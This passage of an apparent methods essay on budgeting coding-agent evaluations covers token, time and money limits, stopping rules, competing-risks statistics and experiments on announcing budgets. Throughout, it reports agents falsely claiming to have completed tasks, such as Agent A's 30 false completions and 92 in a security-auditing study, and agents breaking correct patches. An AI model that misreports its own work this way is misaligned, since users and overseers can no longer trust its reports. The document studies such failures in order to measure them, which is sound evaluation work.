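| OpenHands | 352,100 | 103 s | 99 s | 34% |

A tight token limit would hurt OpenHands most, while a tight limit on computing time would hurt Agentless, which generates several patches and tests them. A token budget does not count Agentless's 728 seconds of computing time. Evaluators who budget in tokens should also state how long the agent may spend running tests. Otherwise, a harness can gain an advantage by moving work from the model to the processor.

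A limit on steps has a similar weakness, because reading one short file and running an hour of tests may each count as one step.

How much a model can do within a time limit depends on the hardware. Hassid and colleagues found that generating a program with the largest Code Llama took 10 times as many FLOPs as with the smallest, but 14 times as long on their machines. They describe the FLOP count as more theoretical, since it assumes perfect use of the hardware, and the time as more realistic but not comparable between machines.

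Fan and colleagues tried to remove differences between services by estimating the model's time from its tokens. They fitted a formula to about 515,000 recorded calls, with GPT-4o-mini as the reference model. The formula adds about 1.5 seconds per call, 5 seconds per thousand tokens written and 0.04 seconds per thousand tokens read. A written token therefore counts for over 100 times as much time as a read token, so adding the two counts together gives a poor measure of time.

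With a money budget, cached tokens are often the largest complication. Many providers charge less when the model rereads text it has recently processed. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the model reads 2.55 million over the whole run. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for repeated text, the bill equals that for 345,000 tokens at full price. The same dollar limit would therefore stop the agent much earlier on a service with no discount. Prices also change, so a pass rate at $10 is hard to compare with one from the following year unless the evaluator publishes the token counts.

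### Limits on a call, a run or a task

A harness can apply several limits at once, and the main reported limit may not be the one that stops the agent. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) asked seven models to design parts of computer chips. In 60 of the tasks, the model wrote a design in a single response, initially capped at 4,096 output tokens. Models that reason at length can reach such a cap before they produce a design. GPT-5 gave no usable answer on 22 of the 60 tasks.

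Bhadra repeated the test eight days later with a cap of 16,384 tokens. GPT-5 went from 28 passing designs to 43 and from fifth place to first. Results for the four models that had never reached the smaller cap changed little.

The cap is the most likely reason for GPT-5's rise, but Bhadra notes other things changed between the tests. The providers may have updated the models, Bhadra had improved the program that extracted designs from the responses, and the scoring software had a different build marker. GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 in the second test was about the size of Opus's normal variation between runs, so GPT-5's first place is uncertain.

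The evaluator must also say whether the budget applies to each run or each task. If an agent has three runs per task and the harness divides the budget equally, a limit of $10 per task leaves $3.33 for each run.

A spending limit on the whole evaluation can make one task's result depend on another's cost. By default, Bhadra's harness would have stopped the run in progress if total spending had reached $300. Agents with expensive early tasks would then have had less money for later ones. The whole project cost $73.78, so the cap is unlikely to have affected the results.

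### What happens at the cutoff

SWE-agent's published score is a state-at-B rate, because its harness submitted unfinished edits at the cutoff. Roughly 20 of the solved tasks depended on this rule, and without them the score would have been about 11.6% instead of 12.5%.

Bhadra used a similar rule for a second set of eight tasks, in which an agent improves an existing chip design. The harness stops an agent that has exceeded its budget and scores the design as it stands. But it checks the tokens, time and number of tool calls only between actions, so it doesn't interrupt a long model call or test. An agent that had spent $9.90 of a $10 budget could still start a call costing $0.50, and the harness would then score the design after $10.40 of spending. The overshoot probably makes little difference in long runs, but it could matter in short ones with a few expensive calls.

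*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. Its agents work for simulated users who add requirements during the session, such as explaining the fix to a student. To pass, the agent must complete the original task and meet the user's requirements within the time limit. The evaluators keep any separate grades for the code and the user's requirements, but a run that reaches the limit fails even if both grades are passes. The clock also runs while the agent waits for the simulated user, so a slow simulator can use up some of the agent's time.

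Wang and colleagues treat a timeout during preparation or final grading as an equipment failure and give the agent no score. But their main results table counts everything except a recorded pass as zero, including equipment failures and tasks that never ran. They warn that some models' low scores, such as Kimi-K3's 6%, therefore partly reflect missing results.

Applied to Agent A, the possible rules give these pass rates:

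| Treatment of the 20 runs that reached the budget | Agent A's pass rate |
|---|---:|
| Submit and score the existing work | 47/100 = 47% |
| Count them all as failures | 42/100 = 42% |
| Leave them out | 42/80 = 52.5% |

The 42% is higher than the declared-and-verified rate of 40% because it includes the two runs in which the agent finished the work but reported that it couldn't.

Scoring the work that exists at the cutoff is better if a real harness could deliver that work, as is often the case with a patch. Giving unfinished sessions no credit makes more sense when the user needs something that only a finished session provides, such as an explanation or a handover. *PersonaCodeBench* tasks often include these, so giving no credit is reasonable there, but it doesn't show how often the agent had written working code before the cutoff.

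### Why leaving out unfinished runs is misleading

The 52.5% is easy to misread because it covers only the runs that Agent A ended itself. Tasks that take longer are often harder, so excluding the runs that reached the budget usually excludes a large share of the failures. Only 5 of the 20 Agent A runs that reached the budget had passing work.

This can even make a larger budget look harmful. Suppose an agent has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. It finishes the easy tasks for $1 each and passes 90% of them, and it finishes the hard tasks for $8 each and passes 20% of them.

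| Budget | Finished runs | Passing runs | Rate over finished runs | Rate over all runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 45% |
| $10 | 100 | 55 | 55% | 55% |

The larger budget lets the agent solve ten more tasks, but its rate over finished runs drops by 35 points.

Wang and colleagues published some results of this kind, with a warning about how the tasks were selected. Claude Fable 5.1, at its highest reasoning effort, passed 77.4% of the 31 tasks that it had finished and received a grade for at every effort setting. It scored 39% on all 100 tasks, but at a lower effort setting, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of leaving tasks out. Only seven tasks met the condition for Claude Opus 5.5, so one more or one fewer pass would change its rate by 14 points.

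Using the same tasks for every setting makes the settings easier to compare, because none of them gets easier tasks. But the result describes only the tasks that the agent could finish under every setting.

Excluding runs that reached their budget can also bias the pass rate downward. This would happen if an agent quickly gave up on hard tasks but kept rechecking correct work until its budget ran out. The safest rule is to keep every run that reached its budget in the denominator and report how many there were. If the equipment failed, the evaluator can repeat the run.

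### Budgets and retries

Instead of giving an agent one long run, a user can give it several shorter ones. If each attempt has a 40% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three passes is

1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 78.4%

But an average of 40% says nothing about how the successes are spread over the tasks. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others. Its average is still 40%, but three attempts give

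½ × (1 − 0.2³) + ½ × 0 = 49.6%

Retries add almost nothing here, because the agent already solves nearly all the tasks it can and will never solve the rest. The first calculation gives the highest possible pass@k for an average of 40%. Any variation in difficulty between tasks lowers pass@k, so evaluators should measure it from repeated runs on each task instead of calculating it from the average.

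Both figures also assume that someone can recognise the passing attempt. Suppose a user has only Agent A's reports, accepts the first report of completion and retries when there isn't one, up to three times. Agent A makes a correct report in 40% of runs, a false one in 30% and none in the other 30%. If every task is equally hard and the attempts are independent, the user ends up with

- good work on 0.40 × (1 + 0.30 + 0.30²) = 55.6% of tasks
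- bad work on 0.30 × (1 + 0.30 + 0.30²) = 41.7% of tasks
- no report of completion on 0.30³ = 2.7% of tasks.

This is well below 78.4%, because the retries end when the agent falsely reports success. Claim precision also stays at 57%, so the user receives more work, but the proportion of good to bad is the same.

Three runs at $10 can cost $30, so they should be compared with one run at $30 or another way of spending $30. Olausson and colleagues tested different splits with GPT-4 on Python problems. Ten initial programs with one repair each (up to 20 programs in total) passed 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh attempts. Two initial programs with ten repairs each (up to 22 in total) passed 0.97 times as often as 22 fresh attempts. They conclude that starting with a variety of programs helps more than repairing a few of them repeatedly. However, the differences are small and GPT-4 was repairing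 short programs, so the best split for a current agent on a large codebase could be quite different.

### One number for a whole range of budgets

An agent's pass rate at $10 is a poor guide to what it can do for $2. Fan and colleagues therefore combine the results for all budgets up to a cap. They plot the share of issues that a system resolves against the amount consumed per issue, measure the area under the curve, and scale it so that the highest possible score is 1. They do this separately for tokens, money, computing time and model time, with caps of 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes and 30 minutes.

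The score has a simple interpretation. If a system resolves a share R of the issues within the cap C, and those issues cost an average of x each, then

area score = R × (1 − x/C)

A system that resolves 40% of issues at an average of $0.25 each, with a cap of $1, scores 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%. The score rises when a system solves more issues or spends less on each.

In Fan and colleagues' results, the ranking of systems depends on the type of budget. With Qwen3-32B, Agentless scores higher than AutoCodeRover under a token budget (46.7% to 37.1%) but lower under a computing-time budget (30.3% to 37.9%). Resolve rates alone, 48% for Agentless and 38% for AutoCodeRover, would not show this reversal.

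But two very different systems can have the same area score, because a low success rate achieved with few resources can give the same area as a high success rate that takes more. With the Llama-3.3-70B model, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands have almost equal token scores, at 17.3% and 17.0%, yet AutoCodeRover resolves 28% of the issues and OpenHands 20%. A user who can use the full budget would prefer AutoCodeRover, but comparing the two areas wouldn't show why.

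The cap can also change which system ranks higher. Suppose one system resolves half the issues at almost no cost and never resolves any more, while another resolves all of them at $5 each. With caps of $6, $10 and $20, the second system scores 17%, 50% and 75%, while the first scores 50% each time.

The formula also leaves out the cost of failed runs. An unresolved issue adds nothing to the area, whether the attempt cost a cent or the whole budget. Fan and colleagues found that with SWE-agent and GPT-4o-mini, failed attempts consumed on average more than four times as much as successful ones. They had to report this separately, though it may be the most important difference between two systems for anyone paying to run them.

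Fan and colleagues also used different stopping rules across harnesses, limiting SWE-agent to $1 per issue but leaving the other four with their default limits on steps or attempts. With 50 issues, each one changes the resolve rate by 2 percentage points, so small differences in the area under the curve are weak evidence. The full curve, with the number of runs still active at each budget, would let readers find the result for their own budget.

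## What a budget curve shows when agents stop before the budget runs out

A curve of pass rate against budget usually flattens somewhere. The plateau is ability-limited if the agent can't solve the remaining tasks however long it works, and stopping-limited if the agent has already ended its runs on those tasks by claiming success or giving up. A reader may mistake a stopping-limited plateau for the limit of the agent's ability.

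If an agent stops at $2, raising its limit from $10 to $100 won't change the result. *Multi-step SWE* reports that most models stopped with more than an hour left on their typical failed step, and concludes that its runs can't show whether more time would help.

### Agent A's exits by cost

Agent A's 100 runs ended as follows:

| Spending when the run ended | Correct claims | Other exits by choice | Runs still active afterwards |
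|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to $2 | 25 | 22 | 53 |
| $2 to $5 | 10 | 11 | 32 |
| $5 to $10 | 5 | 7 | 20 |

The other 40 exits are the 30 false completions and the 10 reports of failure. The remaining 20 runs ended when they reached the $10 budget.

The declared-and-verified rate is 25% at $2, 35% at $5 and 40% at $10. The curve flattens partly because fewer runs are still active. Of the 53 runs active at $2, 19% made a correct claim by $5, and of the 32 active at $5, 16% did so by $10. The success rate among active runs fell only slightly, although these runs could spend another $5 in the second interval, compared with $3 in the first.

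If Agent A behaved the same way under a higher limit, only the outcomes of the 20 runs still active at $10 could change, so its declared-and-verified rate could not exceed 60% at any budget.

Statisticians call outcomes like these competing events, because a run that ends in one way can't also end in another. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies this idea to language models that answer questions within a token limit, with correct and incorrect completion as the competing events. A response that reaches the limit is "right-censored", meaning the evaluator knows only that the model hadn't finished by then. For each budget, the framework estimates the probabilities of correct completion, incorrect completion and no completion. If a coding agent can also report failure, that outcome needs its own category.

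Agents can also stop too late. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the agent's patch after every step and later ran the hidden tests on each version. In the solved runs of one model, Qwen3-Coder, on SWE-bench Verified, the median first correct patch came at step 30 and the median run ended at step 48. A declared-and-verified curve would keep rising between those steps, but in many runs the agent was only checking a patch that already passed, so the extra budget would add declarations of completion rather than new solutions.

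### The Kaplan–Meier error

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the time until an event when some subjects leave the study before the event happens. Medical researchers use it when they lose contact with patients. It is a mistake to apply it to Agent A by treating the 40 other exits as if the evaluator had lost track of those runs.

For each interval, the method takes the share of active runs that did not make a correct claim. It multiplies these shares and subtracts the result from 1:

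1 − 0.75 × (43/53) × (27/32) = 49%

Only 40% of the runs actually ended in a correct claim. The right calculation multiplies the success rate in each interval by the share of all runs that were active when it began:

1 × (25/100) + 0.53 × (10/53) + 0.32 × (5/32) = 25% + 10% + 5% = 40%

This is the cumulative incidence, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines as the probability that the event happens by a given time, before any competing event. When every run has the same budget, an evaluator can just count the correct claims. The longer calculation is useful when budgets differ, because some runs then reach their limit while others are still going.

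The Kaplan–Meier figure is higher because it includes successes that never happened. It assumes the 22 runs that ended by $2 would have succeeded later at the same rate as the runs that continued, which adds 6.9 successes. The 11 exits between $2 and $5 add another 1.7. With the 40 real successes, the total is 49 after rounding.

*Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* describes the same error in studies of hip replacements. A patient who dies can't need a second operation, so researchers who treat patients who died like patients they lost contact with will overestimate how many need one. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, people have interpreted the Kaplan–Meier figure as the risk in an ideal world without the competing events. In that world, Agent A would never end a run with a false completion or a report of failure. Its success rate there would be 49%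 only if the runs that stopped would otherwise have succeeded as often as the runs that continued.

That is doubtful, because the agent probably stops early on different tasks from the ones it continues with. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs by coding agents and found that attempts at the same task tended to have the same result. On a scale where 1 means they always do, the figure was between 0.71 and 0.82 for the four combinations of model and harness. If Agent A's false completions are mostly on tasks it has misread, further work may seldom help, which would make 49% too high, but if many of them need only one small fix to pass, 49% could be too low.

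We can't determine this from the recorded runs. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the assumption that competing events are independent "untestable and unjustifiable". Without that assumption, Agent A's rate at $10 in the imagined world could be anywhere from 40% (if none of the 40 other exits would have led to a correct claim) to 80% (if all of them would have).

### Why reaching the limit proves little

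An agent can use up any budget on a task it can't solve, so a run that reached its limit would not necessarily have succeeded with a larger one.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint testing exercise, describes a model that reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of security exercises. A substantially larger budget still produced almost no improvement, so the plateau seems to reflect the model's ability rather than its budget.

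Some tasks are impossible without outside help. In *Knowing When to Stop*, 34.0% of runs on such tasks used up their whole budget. That share fell to 6.7% when agents had a tool for asking for help. Without help, more tokens would only have prolonged the runs.

Evaluators often draw a budget curve by working out which finished runs would have succeeded under a lower limit. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this for security agents. Success on Cybench rose with the budget, but on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive work, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. This method is good for measuring how many successes a lower limit would lose, because it compares the same runs at every budget. It can't show what an agent would have done if it had kept going after it stopped.

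### Making use of the unspent budget

An evaluator can separate an agent's ability to solve a task from its decision to stop only by giving it another chance after it stops. The main designs for doing this differ in what the agent learns about the oracle's verdict.

| Design | What the agent learns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to continue after every report of completion | Nothing about the verdict, if the message is always the same | The agent may break correct work |
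| Start a fresh attempt with the unspent budget | Nothing, if the new run can't see the old one or its verdict | Someone has to choose between the attempts |
| Tell the agent to continue only when the oracle fails its work | That the submitted work is wrong | The agent can keep guessing until something passes |

Even a fixed message telling the agent to continue can influence it, because the agent may take the message as a sign that its work is wrong. Cim and colleagues found that 1% to 8% of ordinary runs that reached a correct patch later broke it and ended with an incorrect one. In one setting, another 31% broke the patch and then repaired it. Telling the agent to continue could make such damage more or less common.

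Suppose Agent A continues after all 70 of its claims, repairs 6 of the 30 false completions and breaks 2 of the 40 correct results. It ends with 44 correct results. If the harness uses the oracle to send back only the 30 false completions, the same number of repairs gives 46, because the agent has no chance to break the correct ones. The agent would probably repair more than 6, since being sent back reveals that its work is wrong. Some of the improvement would then be due to the oracle.

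A fresh attempt that passes shows that the model can solve the task, but it does not show that the original run could have been repaired. The harness can also leak the oracle's verdict without showing it to any agent. If the harness starts a fresh attempt only when the oracle fails the last one, the verdict determines when the attempts stop.

### What happened when agents had to continue

The best evidence comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks. The two software benchmarks were SWE-bench Pro, with 100 tasks, and Terminal-Bench, with 86. Each model ran each task five times under each of two conditions.

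In the condition without feedback, the harness answered each submission with "Your answer has been saved" and prompted the agent to improve its answer or try a different approach. In the condition with oracle feedback, the harness reported whether each submission was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. In both conditions, it summarised long conversations so the agent could keep working after filling its context window. The harness also ended a run if another language model classified at least three submissions in a row as equivalent.

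| | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gain after the first submission, no feedback | 12.7 points | 8.4 points |
| Gain after the first submission, oracle feedback | 16.0 points | 12.4 points |
| Gain from a budget above the usual range | 0.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Runs with oracle feedback that ended in a correct answer | 68.7% | 65.8% |
| Runs with oracle feedback that ended in repeated answers | 31.0% | 21.0% |
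| Runs with oracle feedback that used up the budget | 0.3% | 13.2% |

An ordinary harness would have ended these runs at the first submission. Much of the plateau it recorded would have come from agents stopping early, since the models could solve more tasks when they were made to keep working. On SWE-bench Pro, most of the gain didn't depend on the oracle. The extra gain from oracle feedback was statistically significant there but not on Terminal-Bench.

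McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved if any of its submissions was correct. This resembles the ever-passed version of pass@budget, except that it considers only submitted work. It could overstate how often a user would get a correct answer from an agent without feedback. On SWE-bench Pro, scoring only the last submission gave the same result, because the models kept their correct answers. On most of the other benchmarks, counting any correct submission inflated the rate.

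The two plateaus also have different causes. On SWE-bench Pro, raising the limit from the usual maximum of about 16 million tokens to 30 million improved results very little. With oracle feedback, only 0.3% of runs reached the new limit, so a higher one could have added at most 0.3 points. Nearly all the unsolved runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. On Terminal-Bench, 13.2% of runs used up 10 million tokens, and all six models were still improving at that point.

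An agent that repeats a rejected answer has probably run out of ideas, which would suggest an ability limit. But the rule against repetition ended these runs, and some of the agents might have found a solution later. Others may have already been right, since some of SWE-bench Pro's tests reject correct work, and an agent with a correct answer has little reason to change it. A bigger budget or a better model would not reliably fix a plateau caused by such tests.

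Oracle feedback also helps more where guessing takes little work. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, further submissions added 25.2 points with oracle feedback and 9.3 without it. The gains continued for 12 or 13 submissions, many of them short answers. On such a benchmark, part of a model's score may come from feedback about which guesses were wrong.

### Changing the budget and the instructions together

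*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) classified how 216 Codex runs on security-auditing tasks ended. An external verifier confirmed 83 successes. Another 92 runs ended in false completion, 29 reached the token limit and 12 had errors. The false completions left a median of 42% of the budget unused, and 88 of the 92 left at least some.

The researchers then raised the limit from 40,000 to 160,000 tokens and told the agent to keep searching and testing until the verifier confirmed success or the budget ran out. Successes rose from 83 (38.4%) to 99 (45.8%).

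The experiment can't show that the agent had been stopping too early, because it raised the limit and added the instruction at the same time. The 16 extra successes could all have come from tasks like those in the 29 runs that had reached the old limit, in which case the larger budget alone would explain the gain. They could also have come from the 92 false completions, in which case the instruction mattered. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed to test the old limit with the instruction and the new limit without it.

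A similar problem affects an experiment by Factory, a company that sells a coding agent. *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) describes 24 tasks in which agents had to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agents could run the original but couldn't read its code or see the hidden tests. Every run by a single agent ended because the agent decided it had finished.

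Factory compared these runs with a system in which one copy of the model wrote the program, another built tests from the original program's behaviour, and a third decided what to do next and when to stop. With this system, the median score rose from 56.7 to 89.3 out of 100 for Claude Fable 5 and from 48.6 to 66.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On gdal, a large tool for processing map data, the single Fable agent stopped after reproducing 36% of the tested behaviour, while the system reached 90%.

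The single agents had chosen to stop, so a larger budget wouldn't have raised their plateau. The hidden tests never leaked, but the system also divided the work differently, gave the programmer feedback and spent far more (14 times as much on gdal). Each combination of task, model and method had only one run, and Opus replaced Fable on six tasks after safety blocks. Factory also plans to sell the approach. The results show that these models can do much more in a different harness, but not how much a simple instruction to continue would have achieved.

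### Fresh attempts instead of longer runs

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones at the same total budget. At the largest budgets, ten runs solved 70.1% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks at least once, while one long run solved 67.3%. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 72.0% and 65.7%. These gains are small, and the method needs an oracle to recognise the successful run.

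Splitting the budget can also leave each run with too few tokens. Ten runs overtook one only when the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-bench Pro and 5 to 10 million on Terminal-Bench. Even at the highest Terminal-Bench budget, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

Srinivasan and colleagues found stronger evidence against restarting. They used recorded runs to simulate a harness that abandons an unpromising run and starts again with the rest of a fixed token budget. In 216 of the 224 versions they tried, letting the original run continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens on average. One reason is that the early part of a run was almost no help in predicting whether that attempt would do better than another attempt at the same task.

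That experiment concerns runs that were still active. Once an agent has declared itself finished, the remaining money may otherwise go unspent, so a restart could still be worthwhile. Attempts at the same task are very similar, which suggests that the gain will often be modest.

### AISI's curves for very large budgets

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that evaluators need large token budgets to measure what recent models can do in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the argument to other fields. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens before a model solved them, and some needed up to 50 million.

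The effect on time horizons is larger. AISI defines time horizons using an 80% chance of success, while METR uses 50%. For the best models on AISI's cyber tasks, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

Agents run out of tokens first on long tasks. AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cyber tasks, and found that the tokens needed rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. When a task takes a person twice as long, an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens and one that takes a week needs billions, although individual tasks vary a lot.

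AISI is right that a rising curve gives only a lower bound on ability, but its agents on the cyber tasks received oracle feedback, so a false claim of success didn't end their runs. An agent that can submit only once might gain much less from a budget of 50 million tokens, because it might never use them. The relation between human time and tokens has a similar limitation because it comes from successful runs. It shows how many tokens a solution takes, but not whether an agent will keep working long enough to reach one.

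### Putting the exits beside the curve

Evaluators should publish the exits at each budget along with the pass rate. The table below shows both for Agent A. The split of its other exits into false completions and reports of failure is invented.

| Budget | Verified claim | False completion | Reported failure | Still active or cut off |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $2 | 25% | 18% | 4% | 53% |
| $5 | 35% | 26% | 7% | 32% |
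| $10 | 40% | 30% | 10% | 20% |

The last row shows that a larger budget could help at most 20% of the runs, while a change that kept the agent working could affect another 40%. In two of the ten runs where the agent reported failure, its work passes, so the evaluator should state the oracle's verdict for the runs that reported failure and for those that reached the limit.

Another agent could have the same 40% pass rate at $10 but falsely declare completion in 5% of its runs, report failure in 5% and be cut off by the budget in 50%. It would be a much better candidate than Agent A for a larger budget, while Agent A would be a better candidate for a different way of deciding when to stop.

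*Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's conversation history, divides all attempts into successes, time limits, step limits, unsuccessful submissions and other outcomes. With some methods, one model often ran out of time and another often ran out of steps, which the success rate alone would not have shown. The breakdown would be more useful if it also separated unsuccessful submissions where the agent claimed success from those where it admitted failure.

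### Whether bad stopping is a lack of ability

A score meant to predict what users will receive from a deployed agent should count every time it stops too soon as a failure. Agent A's user does not benefit from what the model might have produced if something had made it continue. For the agent as deployed, a user could rightly object that separating its ability from its stopping makes excuses for it.

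The same score isn't an upper limit on what the model can do in another harness. On SWE-bench Pro, a message that gave no information about correctness added 12.7 points without any change to the model, and other developers can add such a message too. This matters most in evaluations of dangerous abilities, because someone who wants to misuse a model can prompt it to continue after it first claims to be finished. AISI warns that restricted budgets in these evaluations can lead decision-makers to underestimate an agent.

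Results with oracle feedback need more careful interpretation because the harness gives the agent information it lacked. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where a reliable check already exists, such as when a program can run the code or verify a proof. Developers with a good test suite can expect some of the same benefit, but those who have only the agent's claim that it has finished can't, so the results without feedback are a better guide for them.

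## Whether setting or announcing a budget changes the result

A budget curve drawn from one set of long runs is valid only if the agent would have acted the same way under a smaller limit until that limit stopped it.

That assumption is reasonable when the agent doesn't know its limit, because a $5 run and a $10 run look the same to it until the harness ends the $5 run. But an agent that knows its limit may skip tests, attempt less of the task or submit sooner.

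Agent A's $10 runs give a declared-and-verified rate of 35% at $5, with 26 false completions and 32 runs still active. Suppose the harness had announced a $5 limit, and the agent had reported completion in response in 12 of those 32 runs just before the money ran out. If 5 of the 12 reports were correct, the rate would rise to 40% and false completions to 33, but neither change would show up in the $10 runs.

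Some harnesses disclose the limit only near the end of a run. *ProgramBench* (2026), which tests whether models can rebuild programs from scratch, warns the agent to wrap up when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain. If an evaluator cut those recorded runs at an earlier step to simulate a lower limit, they would lack the warning that a real run with that limit would have included.

### A placebo-controlled experiment

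An evaluator enforces a budget by having the harness end the run at the limit, and discloses it by telling the agent the limit. Comparing unlimited runs with runs under a disclosed limit mixes the effects of enforcement and disclosure. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in an experiment with 5,835 runs and two open models.

Most of the evidence comes from one of the models, Qwen3-Coder-30B, on 136 tasks from HumanEvalFix, a set of short Python functions with bugs. The model receives a faulty function and returns a complete new version. The harness runs hidden tests on it and reports only how many passed. The model can then try again, for up to 10 turns. A run counts as resolved if any tested version passes every test, so the resolved rate is an ever-passed rate.

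The researchers based the caps on the number of tokens used in one attempt, including both input and output. They took the 75th percentile of that number in trial runs on separate tasks, and raised it where necessary to allow an attempt at every trial task. The tight, medium and generous caps were one, two and four times the result. On HumanEvalFix the medium cap was 1,532 tokens. The tight cap would have been 766, but that was too few for a first attempt at 24 tasks, so the researchers raised it to 1,000.

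The main comparison has five conditions, with four runs per task in each. The budget sentence tells the model that the task "has a total budget of 1,532 tokens" and that input and output both count toward it. The placebo is a neutral sentence that describes the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations".

| Sentence added to the prompt | Cap enforced | Runs resolved | Tokens per run |
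|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| Neutral | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the cap without telling the model lowered the resolved rate by 20.0 points (95% interval 15.4 to 25.0). The cap couldn't affect what the model did before the cutoff, so this loss comes from ending runs that would have succeeded with more attempts.

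Enforcement also reduced the tokens used per resolved task from 13,720 to 1,179. Most of that reduction probably came from failed runs. In the uncapped condition without a sentence, 136 of the 544 runs continued until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and those runs must account for most of the 5.5 million tokens used in that condition.

Announcing the cap did not beat the neutral sentence. The difference was −2.8 points (95% interval −6.2 to +0.7), much smaller than the 10 points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. At the tight cap, the difference was −4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2), uncorrected for multiple comparisons. A countdown of remaining tokens at every turn did about as well as a neutral line at every turn (58.0% against 58.7%), and three other wordings of the announcement scored between 54.3% and 58.7%.

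Announcing the budget beat silence by 4.4 points, but the placebo, a neutral sentence, beat silence by 7.2 points (4.0 to 10.5). Without the placebo, the experiment would have seemed to support announcing the budget. Nabi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that any added sentence changes how the model responds.

The neutral sentence may not be entirely neutral, because it mentions that the model is being evaluated. The researchers tried only one such sentence. Compared with one that made no difference, announcing the budget would have looked mildly helpful. The result therefore shows only that the budget sentence did no better than one particular unrelated sentence, not that the stated budget had no effect on the model.

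### How far the result extends

These tasks leave little room for budgeting because the cap allows one to four attempts at a short function, so the agent has no exploration to cut back and few decisions to make about when to test. An agent that has to find a bug in a large repository could make much more use of knowing its budget.

The experiment also can't show how disclosure affects premature claims of completion. In each capped condition, the resolved runs and the runs that hit the cap add up to all 544 runs, so every failed run ended at the cap and none ended because the agent declared itself finished. The agent had little reason to do so, since it was told how many hidden tests had passed.

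The other model, Qwen3-4B, resolved 11.1% of its runs without a cap and none with one, so its results can't show whether announcing a cap matters. On a second set of tasks, 18 short programs from QuixBugs, announcing the medium cap gave the same resolved rate as adding the neutral sentence. Announcing the tight cap appeared to raise the rate by 7.4 points there, but the larger test on HumanEvalFix didn't confirm the gain.

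Nabi and colleagues originally planned to base their main test on a frontier model working on repository-scale issues, but they had no budget for it. They fixed their protocol before collecting the main results and logged later changes, but they didn't register the protocol externally.

### Budget Tracker

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found a much larger effect from announcing the budget. They ran Gemini 3 Flash Preview in mini-swe-agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a limit on tool calls.

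| Limit on tool calls | Resolved without Budget Tracker | Resolved with Budget Tracker |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| 60 | 53.2% | Not reported |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

At the 50-call limit, the agents averaged 45.7 calls with the tracker and 46.0 without it. An 18.6-point difference over 500 tasks is too large to attribute to chance.

After each tool call, Budget Tracker shows the agent how many calls it has used and how many remain. It also begins with advice for four levels of remaining budget. In the original version for web search, the advice is to explore broadly while at least 70% of the budget remains, and to verify a single fact or finalise the answer once less than 30% remains. Liu and colleagues adapted the wording slightly for coding.

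They didn't test neutral text of similar length or the counter without the advice. Neutral text added 7 points for Nabi and colleagues, and if it did the same here, most of the gain would remain. But that figure comes from a different model and much smaller tasks, so subtracting it would be little more than a guess.

### Ramp's token counter

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports nearly the opposite result with the same harness and benchmark. Ramp, which sells software for managing business spending, gave GPT-5.4 a budget of 50,000 tokens and showed it a live count of the tokens used and remaining. Alongside the count, Ramp warned the agent that if it exceeded the budget, its work would not be submitted and it would fail the task.

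In over 14,000 messages from several model families, the agents never mentioned the budget. Ramp says success rates, spending and the number of turns did not meaningfully change. Grading the agent on token efficiency made no observable difference either, and in over 5,000 turns the agent never used a tool for requesting more budget.

An agent's failure to mention its budget is weak evidence that the budget had no effect, since an agent can respond to information without mentioning it. Ramp also reports that success and spending did not change, which is stronger evidence, but it gives no figures or intervals for either, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Ramp has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies need spending controls outside the agent.

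The agent did respond to budget wording when the harness forced it to choose between continuing and stopping at the limit. It continued 97% of the time when the prompt presented continuing as the default, and 79% of the time when the options were presented neutrally.

### What could explain the disagreement

| | Nabi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Ramp |
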